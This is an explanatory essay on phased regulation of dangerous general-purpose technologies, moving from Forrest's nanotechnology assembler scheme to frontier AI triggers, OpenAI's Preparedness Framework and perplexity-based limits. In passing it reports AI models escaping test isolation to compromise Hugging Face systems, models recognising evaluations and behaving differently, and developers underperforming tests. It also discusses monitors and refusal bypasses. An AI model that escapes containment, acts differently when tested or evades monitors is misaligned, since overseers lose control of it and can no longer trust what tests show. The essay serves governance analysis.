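# Phased regulatory control of a dangerous general-purpose technology

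## The four phases and the reasoning behind them

Phased regulatory control is a way of governing a technology that could bring wide benefits but also cause a catastrophe. Regulators match the strictness of the rules to the technology's stage of development. They prepare while the dangerous capability is still theoretical, control it tightly once it works, and relax the rules as engineers show they can contain it. The approach appeals mostly to people who think a ban would fail and an unregulated market would be reckless.

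David Forrest set out the scheme in 1989, in a paper for a course on law and technology policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper was about molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing in which tiny machines build goods by placing individual atoms and molecules. Nobody has built these machines, and today's debate over phased control is mostly about artificial intelligence. But Forrest's version is short and complete, and its parts are easy to see.

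### The assembler and the fear of theft

An assembler, as Forrest used the word, is a programmable machine built from molecule-sized parts, including gears, bearings, motors, conveyor belts and a computer to run them. He took the idea from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* appeared in 1986. Chip-makers and genetic engineers already worked at very small scales, but each with a narrow range of materials. Forrest thought an assembler was general-purpose because it would handle any kind of atom or molecule, so with enough time, energy and design skill it could make any physically possible structure, including another assembler. The machines would copy themselves until there were a trillion trillion of them, and their owner could then reprogram them all to make something else. Forrest's examples of what they might make include steel ten times stronger than today's,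 devices that repair damaged cells, and virus-like weapons that recognise their victims by their genes.

The best-known fear about such machines is "grey goo", in which escaped replicators turn the living world into copies of themselves. Forrest thought such an accident unlikely. An escaped assembler would do little harm unless its designers had built it to operate outdoors, and he cited precautions of Drexler's that would lower the risk further: a cap on the number of copies, dependence on rare molecules, and parts that work only in laboratory or factory conditions. But designers have to choose to include these precautions, and someone who stole a working assembler could try to build a version without them. Forrest's primary concern was theft by people who would abuse the machine. Safety rules for honest developers would not stop such a thief, and he concluded that the problem was one of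 national security as well as safety regulation.

Forrest's scheme relies on two protections, both taken from Drexler. The "sealed assembler laboratory" is his form of laboratory containment, meaning barriers that let people experiment with the technology while nothing dangerous leaves the building. It would let information, but not atoms, pass in and out. The "active shield" is his form of outside protection, meaning defences in the world at large that keep a released system from causing catastrophe. This shield would suppress hostile nanomachines, whoever had built them. It would be automated because an attack might be over in minutes or seconds.

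Forrest did not expect the shield to be perfect. A coarse shield would be cheap to build, but hostile machines would do local damage before the defenders beat them back. A fine one, with several defenders in every cubic micron, would stop them early but cost much more. Any shield would also involve some surveillance, and he left society to decide how much it would tolerate. In 1989 the assembler, the laboratory and the shield were all hypothetical.

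### The phases

Phase 1 is the period before the breakthrough, which is the first working instance of the dangerous capability. In Forrest's case, the breakthrough is the first assembler. To prepare, experts write safety standards alongside the research, security tightens as success comes closer, and the rules and the agency that enforces them are in place before the phase ends.

In Phase 2, an assembler exists but no laboratory can reliably contain one. Controls are strictest in this phase, with inspectors watching developers closely and guards protecting both the machines and the techniques for making them. Companies may sell some products after an extensive safety review, though Forrest thought that anything containing a replicating assembler should quite possibly wait for Phase 3. One of the main goals of Phase 2 is to build a sealed laboratory, which would bring the phase to an end.

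Phase 3 begins when sealed laboratories exist and lasts until the active shield is in place. Anybody can now experiment safely, so most of the close monitoring can stop. But making products for use outside the laboratories still requires an "open" assembler, one outside a sealed laboratory, run under heavy security. Designers would send their work for review, and a secure facility would make the designs that passed. Forrest wanted sealed laboratories to be widely available partly because an inventor with a good laboratory and a route to market has little reason to build an assembler in private. That reasoning is sensible for inventors, but access to a laboratory would not deter somebody who wants to build a weapon, so the open facilities stay guarded.

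In Phase 4 the shield is working, the secure facilities close, and assemblers can circulate outside laboratories. Forrest expected market pressure, and perhaps lawsuits, to replace much of the regulator's work. He still saw a need for safety standards, because bad machines could do local damage and somebody would have to decide whether a developer had been negligent.

| Phase | Security | Commercial access | Public benefit |
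|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The dangerous capability does not exist yet | Tightens as the breakthrough approaches | No assembler products to sell | None yet from assemblers; early debate of the risks heads off needless fears |
| 2. The capability exists, but no laboratory can reliably contain it | Heaviest: close monitoring, guarded machines and know-how | Reviewed products only; replicating machines probably wait | Some early products, and reassurance from inspections |
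| 3. Laboratories can contain it, but the outside world has no protection | Light for work in sealed laboratories, heavy for open assemblers | Anyone may design; secure facilities make what passes review | Wide experimentation and a growing range of approved products |
| 4. The outside world has protection | Secure facilities close; the shield does the work | Assemblers widely available | The full range of uses, with some local damage still possible |

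Phase 1 ends when a danger arrives, while Phases 2 and 3 each end when a protection arrives. Control therefore rises towards the breakthrough and then falls in two steps, first for research and later for everything else.

The danger begins when the first developer succeeds, even if the regulator is unready or unaware, while protections exist only if someone funds them and makes them work. The length of Phase 2 therefore depends on when two engineering projects are finished, the first assembler and the sealed laboratory. If the laboratory is ready first, Phase 2 never happens. If the active shield turns out to be impossible, Phase 3 never ends and the temporary security becomes permanent. Each change of phase also needs a trigger, a measured event or official finding that brings the next phase's rules into force. Forrest described the events but did not specify who would declare that they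 had happened.

### What Forrest took for granted

Forrest presented this as one plausible scenario, and it rests on three assumptions. The first is that development would go ahead, because small laboratories could hide the work and no country could verify a worldwide ban. The second, which he called a major assumption, is that the United States would develop the sealed laboratory at the same time as the assembler and would also develop the active shield. The third is that there would be few enough critical development centres to inspect, or that the government would pay for a large corps of inspectors because the stakes were so high.

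The plan depends most on its funding assumption. Private developers have little reason to build a shield, because it protects everybody, including people who paid nothing towards it, whereas an assembler would make its owner rich. A government that subsidised assemblers while neglecting the protections would therefore enter Phase 2 with no way out of it.

The other two assumptions conflict. If small laboratories can hide from the inspectors who enforce a ban, they can also hide from the inspectors of Phase 2. Forrest's partial answer was to require developers to notify the agency before they built such a machine, as American law already required of anyone making a new chemical. With civil and criminal penalties behind the rule, he expected most firms and researchers to comply. A ban would give all of them a reason to hide. He suggested a separate national-security task force to find those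 who stayed hidden. These measures are reasonable, but he most feared the secret developer with bad intentions, and against that person the scheme depends on finishing the shield in time.

### Reynolds's three models

In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, the law professor Glenn Reynolds (2003) compared three regimes for the same technology: prohibition, restriction to the military, and modest regulation alongside a strong civilian research sector.

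Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was a prominent advocate of prohibition, and proposed in 2000 that researchers give up some lines of work altogether. Reynolds (2001), in *Environmental Regulation of Nanotechnology*, thought a ban could not hold, though one that did would prevent every harm the technology could do. A narrow ban on assemblers would leave nearly all the preliminary research legal and push only the last step underground, while a broad one would cover chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology. Investigators would have no equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant to look for, since researchers often built the necessary microscopes themselves. Honest scientists would meanwhile have to wait for permits. Worst of all, a ban that stopped 99.999% of the research would leave the rest to rogue states, and nobody else would be able to develop countermeasures. According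 to Reynolds, participants at a 1999 conference on the subject had already agreed that renunciation was impossible.

Restricting the technology to the military is attractive because the stakes are high and secrecy might work for a time. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anybody thinks of it. Reynolds retold the story of a small company with no government contracts that tried to patent an invention, only for its executives to learn that it contained a classified idea about producing fissionable material. The law barred them from their own work until the relevant staff had security clearance. He expected worse trouble with nanotechnology, where experiments are cheaper and more people have the knowledge. He also thought that classified programmes produce less reliable technology, because fewer outsiders find the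 faults, and that a military monopoly on new medical treatments would let Pentagon officials decide who gets cures.

Reynolds's model for modest regulation was the handling of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. Biologists paused some experiments in the 1970s and drew up safety guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health adopted for the research it funded. Officials relaxed the guidelines as experience showed that the early fears were mostly overblown, and an industry grew in the meantime. Reynolds recommended the same mixture of professional self-regulation and government coordination and monitoring for nanotechnology.

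Reynolds's case is weakest on abuse, which he, like Forrest, considered the real problem, rather than accidents. The recombinant DNA rules dealt with accidents among scientists who wanted to avoid them, and the organisms people had feared proved to be no real threat. Success under those conditions is weak evidence about a technology that hostile people would want to steal. Reynolds conceded as much in discussing licensing, which he thought would give incomplete protection at best because determined offenders would get round the rules.

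Forrest's scheme combines elements of two of these models in sequence. His Phase 1 looks much like modest regulation. His Phase 2 has guards, as in the military model, but keeps a civilian regulator and allows for commerce. Forrest and Reynolds disagree mainly about timing: Reynolds wanted regulators to move in small steps and learn from experience, while Forrest wanted a working agency before the breakthrough. Rules based on experience come too late if a dangerous capability arrives suddenly, but an agency built for the worst case may spend years policing harmless work if the capability arrives gradually.

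### What became of the assembler

When Forrest was writing, estimates for the arrival of the first assembler ranged from 2000 to 2030, and he wanted most of the regulatory framework ready within ten years. No general assembler has appeared. The proposal also changed in a way he had not planned.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the discussion of safeguards from Drexler's book through Forrest's paper to the Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code that grew out of a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California. Under the early text, developers could build replicators as long as none could copy itself in a natural environment. In version 4, the Foresight Institute, the non-profit organisation behind the code, said that designers of molecular manufacturing systems should use no self-replicating machines, and that any other use of them should take place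 only in approved and controlled circumstances.

"Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Drexler, was behind the change. They proposed fixing the molecular tools in place inside a factory, where small parts join to make larger ones until the product is big enough to use. A machine taken out of such a factory would be inert. The design also would not reduce performance. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) stressed that systems that do not replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient. He also complained that talk of goo had drawn attention away from serious matters such as strategic competition.

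Forrest's phases leave little room for this remedy. He asked how to contain the dangerous machine, while Phoenix and Drexler asked whether anybody needed to build it. But the factory design mainly removes the risk of an accident, which Forrest had never ranked as the main danger. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that looked into the subject in about 2015, pointed out that molecular factories could still build more factories, and that a small group might use them to mass-produce weapons cheaply. Drexler suggested designing factories that can make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. If a thief got hold of a less restricted factory, Forrest's problem of containing a dangerous machine would return.

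Official interest faded before any of this was tested. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines, their release into nature and possible defensive technologies. The final law required only a one-time study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible, a change that Freitas and Merkle regretted. Experts never agreed on feasibility. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the reviews, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them as a forecast, and Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy itself found no focused research effort anywhere and judged that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk.

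Forrest later represented the Foresight Institute in the international effort to write nanotechnology standards. In the institute's *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, he called the process glacial because the committee still had no ratified definition of "nanotechnology" after three years. He had counted on standards being ready before the breakthrough, and the breakthrough turned out to be far enough off to leave more than enough time for them.

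### Why the argument moved to AI

Frontier AI is now the main case because, unlike the assembler, it exists. Companies build general-purpose AI systems and sell access to them, and people debating how to control these systems can examine what they do.

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Its *weights* are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes them for anyone to download. *Training compute* is the total calculation used to produce a model. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human work. Forrest imagined something similar for his own technology, with limited assemblers building better ones until a general assembler emerged.

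AI suits Forrest's assumptions better than nanotechnology did in that training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing hardware, so few developers are at the front and their data centres are hard to hide. It suits them much worse when it comes to containment. Forrest's sealed laboratory held atoms in and let information through, which was safe enough for a machine made of atoms, but a trained model is information, so such a laboratory would not contain it. A thief could copy the weights and leave the original in place, and a developer who has published them cannot recall the copies.

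## Choosing the events that change the phase

Somebody has to notice the event that ends a phase and have the authority to declare it. This is harder for AI than for the assembler, which would either build a copy of itself or fail. AI models improve gradually, so a regulator has to choose a level of capability and treat it as the breakthrough.

A regulator can choose among four main kinds of trigger: an input measure, usually training compute; a test of what a model can do; a finding by experts or officials; and a demonstration that a protection works. Compute measures and capability tests suit the end of Phase 1, while demonstrated protections suit the ends of Phases 2 and 3. A finding by experts or officials could end any of these phases.

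### If-then commitments

The best-known triggers for AI are *if-then commitments*. A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks along these lines. The promise appeals partly because people can agree to it without agreeing on when the danger will come. Those who expect it soon get protections soon, and those who doubt it will ever come expect to pay for little more than testing.

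Karnofsky's main example was a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The "if" half has to define who counts as a novice and how much help is too much. He suggested somebody with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model meets the condition if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

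The "then" half requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice out of the model and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. A developer who cannot meet both requirements should not release the model or even store it.

To apply the "if" half, a developer needs a test. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, then compare their success with a group without the model. Nobody can run it, because the successful participants would have made weapons. Karnofsky described several substitutes. Participants could work with a harmless organism that presents similar difficulties. A human expert could instead play the part of the model over a chat service, and researchers could turn the transcripts into automated questions. The cheapest option, and the most common when he was writing, was to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

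These question-and-answer tests are more informative when a model does badly. A model that cannot answer the questions would probably make a poor weapons adviser, but one that answers them well may still be unable to guide somebody through practical work. A developer who relies on easy tests therefore has to leave a margin, which Karnofsky called a buffer, by acting when the capability looks near rather than waiting for proof that it has arrived.

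The "then" half of the commitment requires protections that engineers know how to build, or can learn to build in time. In 2024 users could still get around models' refusals with prompts, and anyone with the weights could remove the refusal training. If the protections are not ready when the capability arrives, the commitment becomes a promise to stop. Karnofsky did not expect companies to keep that promise voluntarily when it meant giving up large commercial opportunities, and he thought regulation would eventually be necessary. In the meantime he allowed for escape clauses, which would release a developer if a rival outside the scheme was close to building a more capable model. Careful companies might refuse to sign without such a clause, but it can release a developer from the commitment when competition is most intense and the developer is most likely to cut corners.

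### Comparing the four triggers

| Trigger | What it measures | How people can game it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The calculation that goes into a model | Stop just below the line, or shift work to a stage outside the rule | Better methods produce the same model with less compute |
| Tested capability | Performance on tasks linked to a danger | Make little effort to draw out the model's best work | Models outgrow the tests or recognise them |
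| Expert or official finding | Informed judgement of all the evidence | Choose friendly assessors or restrict what they see | Assessors can update it, if they keep their skills and access |
| Demonstrated protection | Whether a barrier holds against attack | Test it against weak attackers | Stronger models and attackers overtake it |

The main advantage of a compute trigger is that it can apply before the dangerous model exists, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins. Inspectors also do not need to understand biology or hacking to enforce it. But compute is only loosely connected to danger, and the connection changes as training methods improve.

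Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. If methods become three times as efficient over the next year, a developer can build an equally capable model with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If they become 60 times as efficient, the developer needs only about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The regulator has to lower the threshold to match if it is to keep covering equally capable models, and each cut risks bringing in smaller developers whose work is harmless.

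Both rates are assumptions, and the gap between them shows how much depends on a quantity regulators would struggle to measure promptly. Efficiency gains seem to matter a great deal at the moment. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary from late 2026, an employee of the model-testing organisation METR, writing in a personal capacity, attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to efficiency gains. A compute line is therefore most useful as a cheap first filter that officials can use to choose which models to test.

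Capability tests measure danger more directly, but they are sometimes wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A test that detects 80% of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others would miss 20 dangerous models and flag 90 safe ones.

- It flags 80 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has a 47% chance of being dangerous (80 out of 170).
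- It passes 20 dangerous models and 810 harmless ones. A model that passes still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous (20 out of 830).

If the test detects only half of the dangerous models, the risk after a pass rises to 5.8% (50 out of 860). Whether 2.4% or 5.8% is acceptable depends on the harm, and either would be alarming for a model that could help start a pandemic. Slightly more than half of the flagged models are harmless, so a flag would justify holding a model back for better tests but would be a poor basis for a permanent ban.

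The initial 10% matters as much as the quality of the test. As models approach the danger line, a larger share will be over it. If half of the models are dangerous, a model that passes the same 80% test still has about an 18% chance of being dangerous. A regulator who keeps using the same test and pass mark will get less reassurance from a pass each year.

Detection may also get worse. Karnofsky warned that different prompts, further training or extra tools can reveal abilities that a test missed, so testers need skill and time to get the model's best performance. A developer who wants its model to pass has an obvious reason not to provide skilled testers or enough time. In his November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected future models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave differently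 in it, and repeating the test would not help much if the model recognises it every time.

The main case for an expert or official finding is that nobody knows the true error rates, so somebody has to interpret the results. Findings are also useful where the danger is hard to define. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asked what a pause on recursive self-improvement would prohibit. It is unclear whether the pause should cover a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best result. A panel can judge such cases one at a time, though developers would then be less certain about what the law allows.

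The reliability of a finding depends partly on who makes it. Lorica doubted that a laboratory's own assessment would be enough, and that government agencies could hire enough people who understand the systems. Private testing firms could fill the gap, but he pointed to the credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis and were paid by the banks that issued them. Independent funding would reduce that conflict of interest. Assessors also need access to unreleased models, because otherwise a developer can influence the finding by choosing what they see.

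Using a demonstrated protection as the trigger tests whether a barrier holds when skilled people attack it. It also gives developers a reason to build protections, because success earns them looser rules. However, the regulator may declare success too early. A regulator that wrongly announces the breakthrough can lift the restrictions later, after some delay, but one that wrongly accepts a protection cannot undo the mistake if a developer then publishes the weights. Loosening should therefore require stronger evidence than tightening. Approval should also be limited to a stated level of capability, because a barrier that contains one model may not contain its successor.

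### How OpenAI uses High and Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the clearest current example of capability triggers. The first version, published in December 2023, set four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. By Karnofsky's account, OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored high or lower. The company revised the framework in 2025. According to the summary in Financial Express's *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*, High now covers AI that could make existing threats worse, and Critical covers AI that could create new ways of causing serious harm.

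The definitions are more concrete in each field. In cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can either find previously unknown flaws in secure systems on its own or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

OpenAI first treated a launch as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. It applied the rating as a precaution in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. It had done the same for biology in 2025. A precautionary rating reverses the usual burden of proof, because the protections apply until the developer can show that the capability is absent. This is sensible when tests are weak, and in the example above it means treating the 47% as a reason to act.

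In August 2026 OpenAI did the same at the higher level. An unreleased model, Astra, performed well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out Critical. It stressed that the assessment was preliminary, but paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and better protection for the weights. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI made the rating final. It said that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Astra was OpenAI's first model at this level, and the company released it that month as GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions on its cyber capabilities.

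The Astra case shows some strengths of this kind of trigger. OpenAI had written down the level in advance, acted on provisional evidence and accepted some delay. But it also wrote the definition, ran the tests, declared the result and decided that its own safeguards were good enough for release. It planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before release, but outside evaluators have less power than a regulator who can refuse permission.

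The framework was also becoming outdated by the time the trigger fired. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the document, much of which dated from 2023, as the company's models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. OpenAI said it was tightening its safeguards, and early thresholds do need revision. But a company that can rewrite the rules as it reaches them could also loosen them. A regulator could keep the flexibility and reduce this risk by requiring notice and outside approval for any change that weakens a trigger.

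### How early the trigger has to come

About seven months passed between OpenAI's first High rating for cybersecurity and its first Critical one. A company can change its own controls in that time, but a government that has to consult, legislate and hire inspectors may need longer. If the rules take time to come into force, the trigger has to be set at a capability level some way below the dangerous one.

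The size of the gap depends on how long the rules take and how fast capability doubles:

safety margin = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If rules take 12 months to come into force and capability doubles every four months, capability will grow eightfold before the rules apply. The trigger must therefore be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every seven months, it will grow by a factor of about 3.3 over the same period, so the trigger can be set at the dangerous level divided by 3.3.

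These doubling times come from research on *time horizons*. A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half of the time. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1", published in January 2026, put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. Later estimates were between the two. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated 4.2 months in May using METR's stricter 80% success rate, and Anthropic estimated roughly four months in June. At 89 days, a 12-month lead time would require a roughly 17-fold margin.

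Suppose regulators believed that a model became dangerous when it could complete 40-hour hacking tasks. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubled every four months, regulators would have to act at five hours. If it doubled every seven months, they would have to act at about 12. Acting too early restricts models well short of the danger, some of which may never be used for anything harmful, while acting too late leaves the most capable models under the old rules for months.

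Task length is only a proxy for danger. A model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and some short tasks are more dangerous than some long ones. A capability could also appear suddenly when a model acquires one missing skill, and a smooth trend would give no warning of this. The measure is also becoming outdated. METR said in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The calculation is still useful because it requires a regulator to state how long its rules will take.

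A regulator can reduce the margin by shortening the delay. If officials have already written the rules and need only three months to bring them into force, the margin at a four-month doubling time falls from a factor of eight to about 1.7. The trigger can then be much closer to the danger line, so fewer harmless models face restrictions.

### The perplexity proposal

Pachocki's essay, published on 22 November 2026, proposed a different measure of progress. A language model is trained to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and *perplexity* measures how well it does so on text kept out of its training data. For each token, the tester looks at the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. In symbols, for N tokens:

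log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability given to the correct token)

Perplexity is the exponential of this number. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero. Assuming natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

OpenAI's models went from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then to below 0.8. According to Pachocki, a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and he expected further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He did not know what they would be and admitted that OpenAI might not be testing for them. He argues that new abilities emerge from better *pretraining*, the first and most general stage of training, so developers should watch progress there instead of relying only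 on tests for dangers they have already thought of.

Perplexity also avoids the main problem with a compute threshold. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, perplexity can improve even if compute stays the same. Pachocki was particularly worried about AI systems discovering such methods, which he thought could lead to a rapid series of advances as soon as 2027.

He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted a series of capability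 thresholds, each of which a developer could cross only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. The conditions for crossing the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. This combines two of the triggers, since development stops when a model reaches a measured capability and continues once the developer has demonstrated the required protection.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the proposal's first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki offered the range of 0.68 to 0.70 as a forecast of new capabilities and did not propose it as a limit. Without a number or an enforcer, developers have nothing to violate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a law letting public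 agencies or licensed testers block a model, which would at least provide an enforcer.

Scores are also hard to compare between laboratories, because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI's published figures come from a test on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, as the Spanish-language trade publication Diario TI noted. There is good reason to keep the test text private, because a developer that trained on it would get an artificially low score. An independent body could hold a common test set and run every company's models on it.

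Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible under favourable conditions. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, close to the score for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test set, and the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Suleyman called the access a special case. For wider use he suggested bits per byte, which measures prediction per byte of text instead of per token. Companies would then not need to divide text in the same way, but they would still need to agree on the test text.

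The most serious objection is that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason step by step before answering, so a perplexity limit would hardly have detected it. Pachocki acknowledged this weakness. Developers could also easily exploit it by stopping pretraining just short of the limit and putting their effort into the later stages.

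Even for pretraining, nobody is sure where a limit should go. Pachocki conceded that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Text contains some randomness that no model can predict, so the lowest achievable score is above zero, but nobody knows by how much. As models approach that floor, he expected smaller improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger jumps in ability. Equally spaced thresholds would therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability, so regulators would have to place later thresholds closer together.

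Given these problems, perplexity would be a poor sole trigger, but it could still signal when a model needs more testing. A regulator could require developers to report their scores and, after any large improvement, to run a full set of capability tests, including tests for dangers nobody had expected. Detecting an improvement would only require comparing models from the same laboratory, so the scheme could start before companies agree on a common standard.

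### Different phases at the same time

The four phases assume that a technology has one dangerous capability. A general-purpose technology has several, and they develop at different speeds. When OpenAI launched two new models on 17 November 2026, it assessed biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement separately. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), reported the ratings:

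| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |

There is a good case that AI has reached Phase 2 in cybersecurity. Models can find and exploit unknown flaws, and in July 2026 OpenAI models under test got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Biology is less clear, because a regulator would have to decide whether making existing threats worse already counts as the breakthrough. In autonomy, the most feared capability is full recursive self-improvement, which Pachocki treated as something developers should avoid. Autonomy therefore still belongs in Phase 1, though perhaps near the end.

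The phases also differ because they depend on the protections in place. Software companies can fix the flaws that hackers use, but this doesn't stop biological weapons. Karnofsky noted that restrictions on DNA synthesis and other key materials might make such weapons impractical even for someone with expert advice. A country with good controls on materials could therefore reach a later phase in biology than its neighbour, even if both use the same model.

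A regulator can respond by declaring a phase for each domain, with its own trigger and its own conditions for loosening. But all of these abilities are in one set of weights, so a thief who steals a model for its hacking skills also gets its knowledge of biology. The rules for the strictest domain should therefore determine how a developer stores the weights and whether it can publish them. Rules for particular uses can follow the phase of the domain concerned, so that a hospital does not lose its medical assistant because the same model is dangerous in cybersecurity. This depends on filters that reliably separate the uses. Where they fail, the rules for the strictest domain have to apply to access too.

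Self-improvement needs special treatment because it affects the timetable for everything else. If AI systems speed up AI research, capabilities in cybersecurity and biology will probably double faster too. If the doubling time fell from four months to three, the margin for a 12-month lead time would rise from eightfold to 16-fold. A regulator who finds that a model has crossed a self-improvement threshold should therefore lower the triggers in the other domains or bring the rules for those domains into force sooner.

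## Preparing before the capability exists

In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Control is easy at first, because few people depend on the technology, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harms are clear, companies and users depend on it and will resist controls. A regulator in Phase 1 faces the early part of this dilemma, because it is writing rules for a capability that does not exist yet.

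Regulators have since done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews the cases where control worked. New machines often release familiar pollutants, so regulators can predict the damage. Nuclear power stations and airliners can fail in ways too complicated to predict, but they have few operators, almost everybody accepts strict rules for them, and engineers can add several layers of protection. Scientific research is also fairly easy to control, even when its dangers are unknown, because public agencies pay for much of it and can withhold the money. The article acknowledges that some of these successes may have been luck.

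Control has been harder when scientists discovered a new way of causing harm, when the effects depended on how people used a general tool, or when one name covered many different activities. The article puts AI and nanotechnology in this last group. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few developers and large facilities, which makes control easier. But private companies pay for most of the work, so a government cannot control it by refusing grants, and people disagree much more about whether strict control is necessary.

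A regulator's jobs in Phase 1 are to write standards, require notice of dangerous work, create an agency with enough power, and keep stricter measures possible later.

### Standards and notice

Forrest wanted experts to agree on safe laboratory procedures, tests for hazardous assemblers and standard designs before the breakthrough. He favoured consensus standards, which producers, users and other interested groups write together, because companies usually know more about a new technology than officials do. But he doubted that voluntary compliance would be enough. Voluntary standards had worked where people understood the risks well and fear of lawsuits kept companies careful, and he thought people might not understand nanotechnology's risks well enough. Lawsuits could not replace regulation either, because no developer could pay for a ruined biosphere and no one would survive to receive compensation.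 An agency would therefore have to adopt and enforce the standards.

A *specification standard* tells developers what to build or do. Forrest's example was a rule that every assembler must have a hardware counter that limits how often it copies itself. A *performance standard* sets a required result, such as no assembler copying itself for more than 20 generations, and lets the developer choose the method. Inspectors can quickly check for a counter, but requiring one prevents developers from using a better design. The performance standard allows better designs but requires more monitoring.

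Forrest would begin with performance standards for the machines and fixed procedures for containing them. Once engineers had tried various designs, the agency could turn the most successful ones into specifications, preferably with a way to replace those specifications when better designs appeared.

The same choice arises with the security of model weights. A specification standard might require a developer to keep weights on computers with no internet connection. A performance standard might require that a skilled team be unable to copy them in six months. The performance standard suits Phase 1 better, because nobody knows which defences will hold against future attackers. But a test by a weak team would give false reassurance, so a regulator could sensibly also require a few basic procedures until good tests exist.

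Forrest modelled his notice rule on the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers new chemicals. His rule would have applied to any assembler-based device that might pose an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. His main examples were machines that could significantly alter their surroundings on their own, such as steel-eating termites, or copy themselves in nature, including inside people. He also counted building a device in a laboratory as manufacture, so developers would have had to give notice before the first experiment rather than the first sale.

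The training run is the nearest equivalent to manufacture for AI. A duty that begins at release would miss the months in which a developer trains, tests and uses a model internally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, so a model can cause harm before a product launch.

### An agency with enough power

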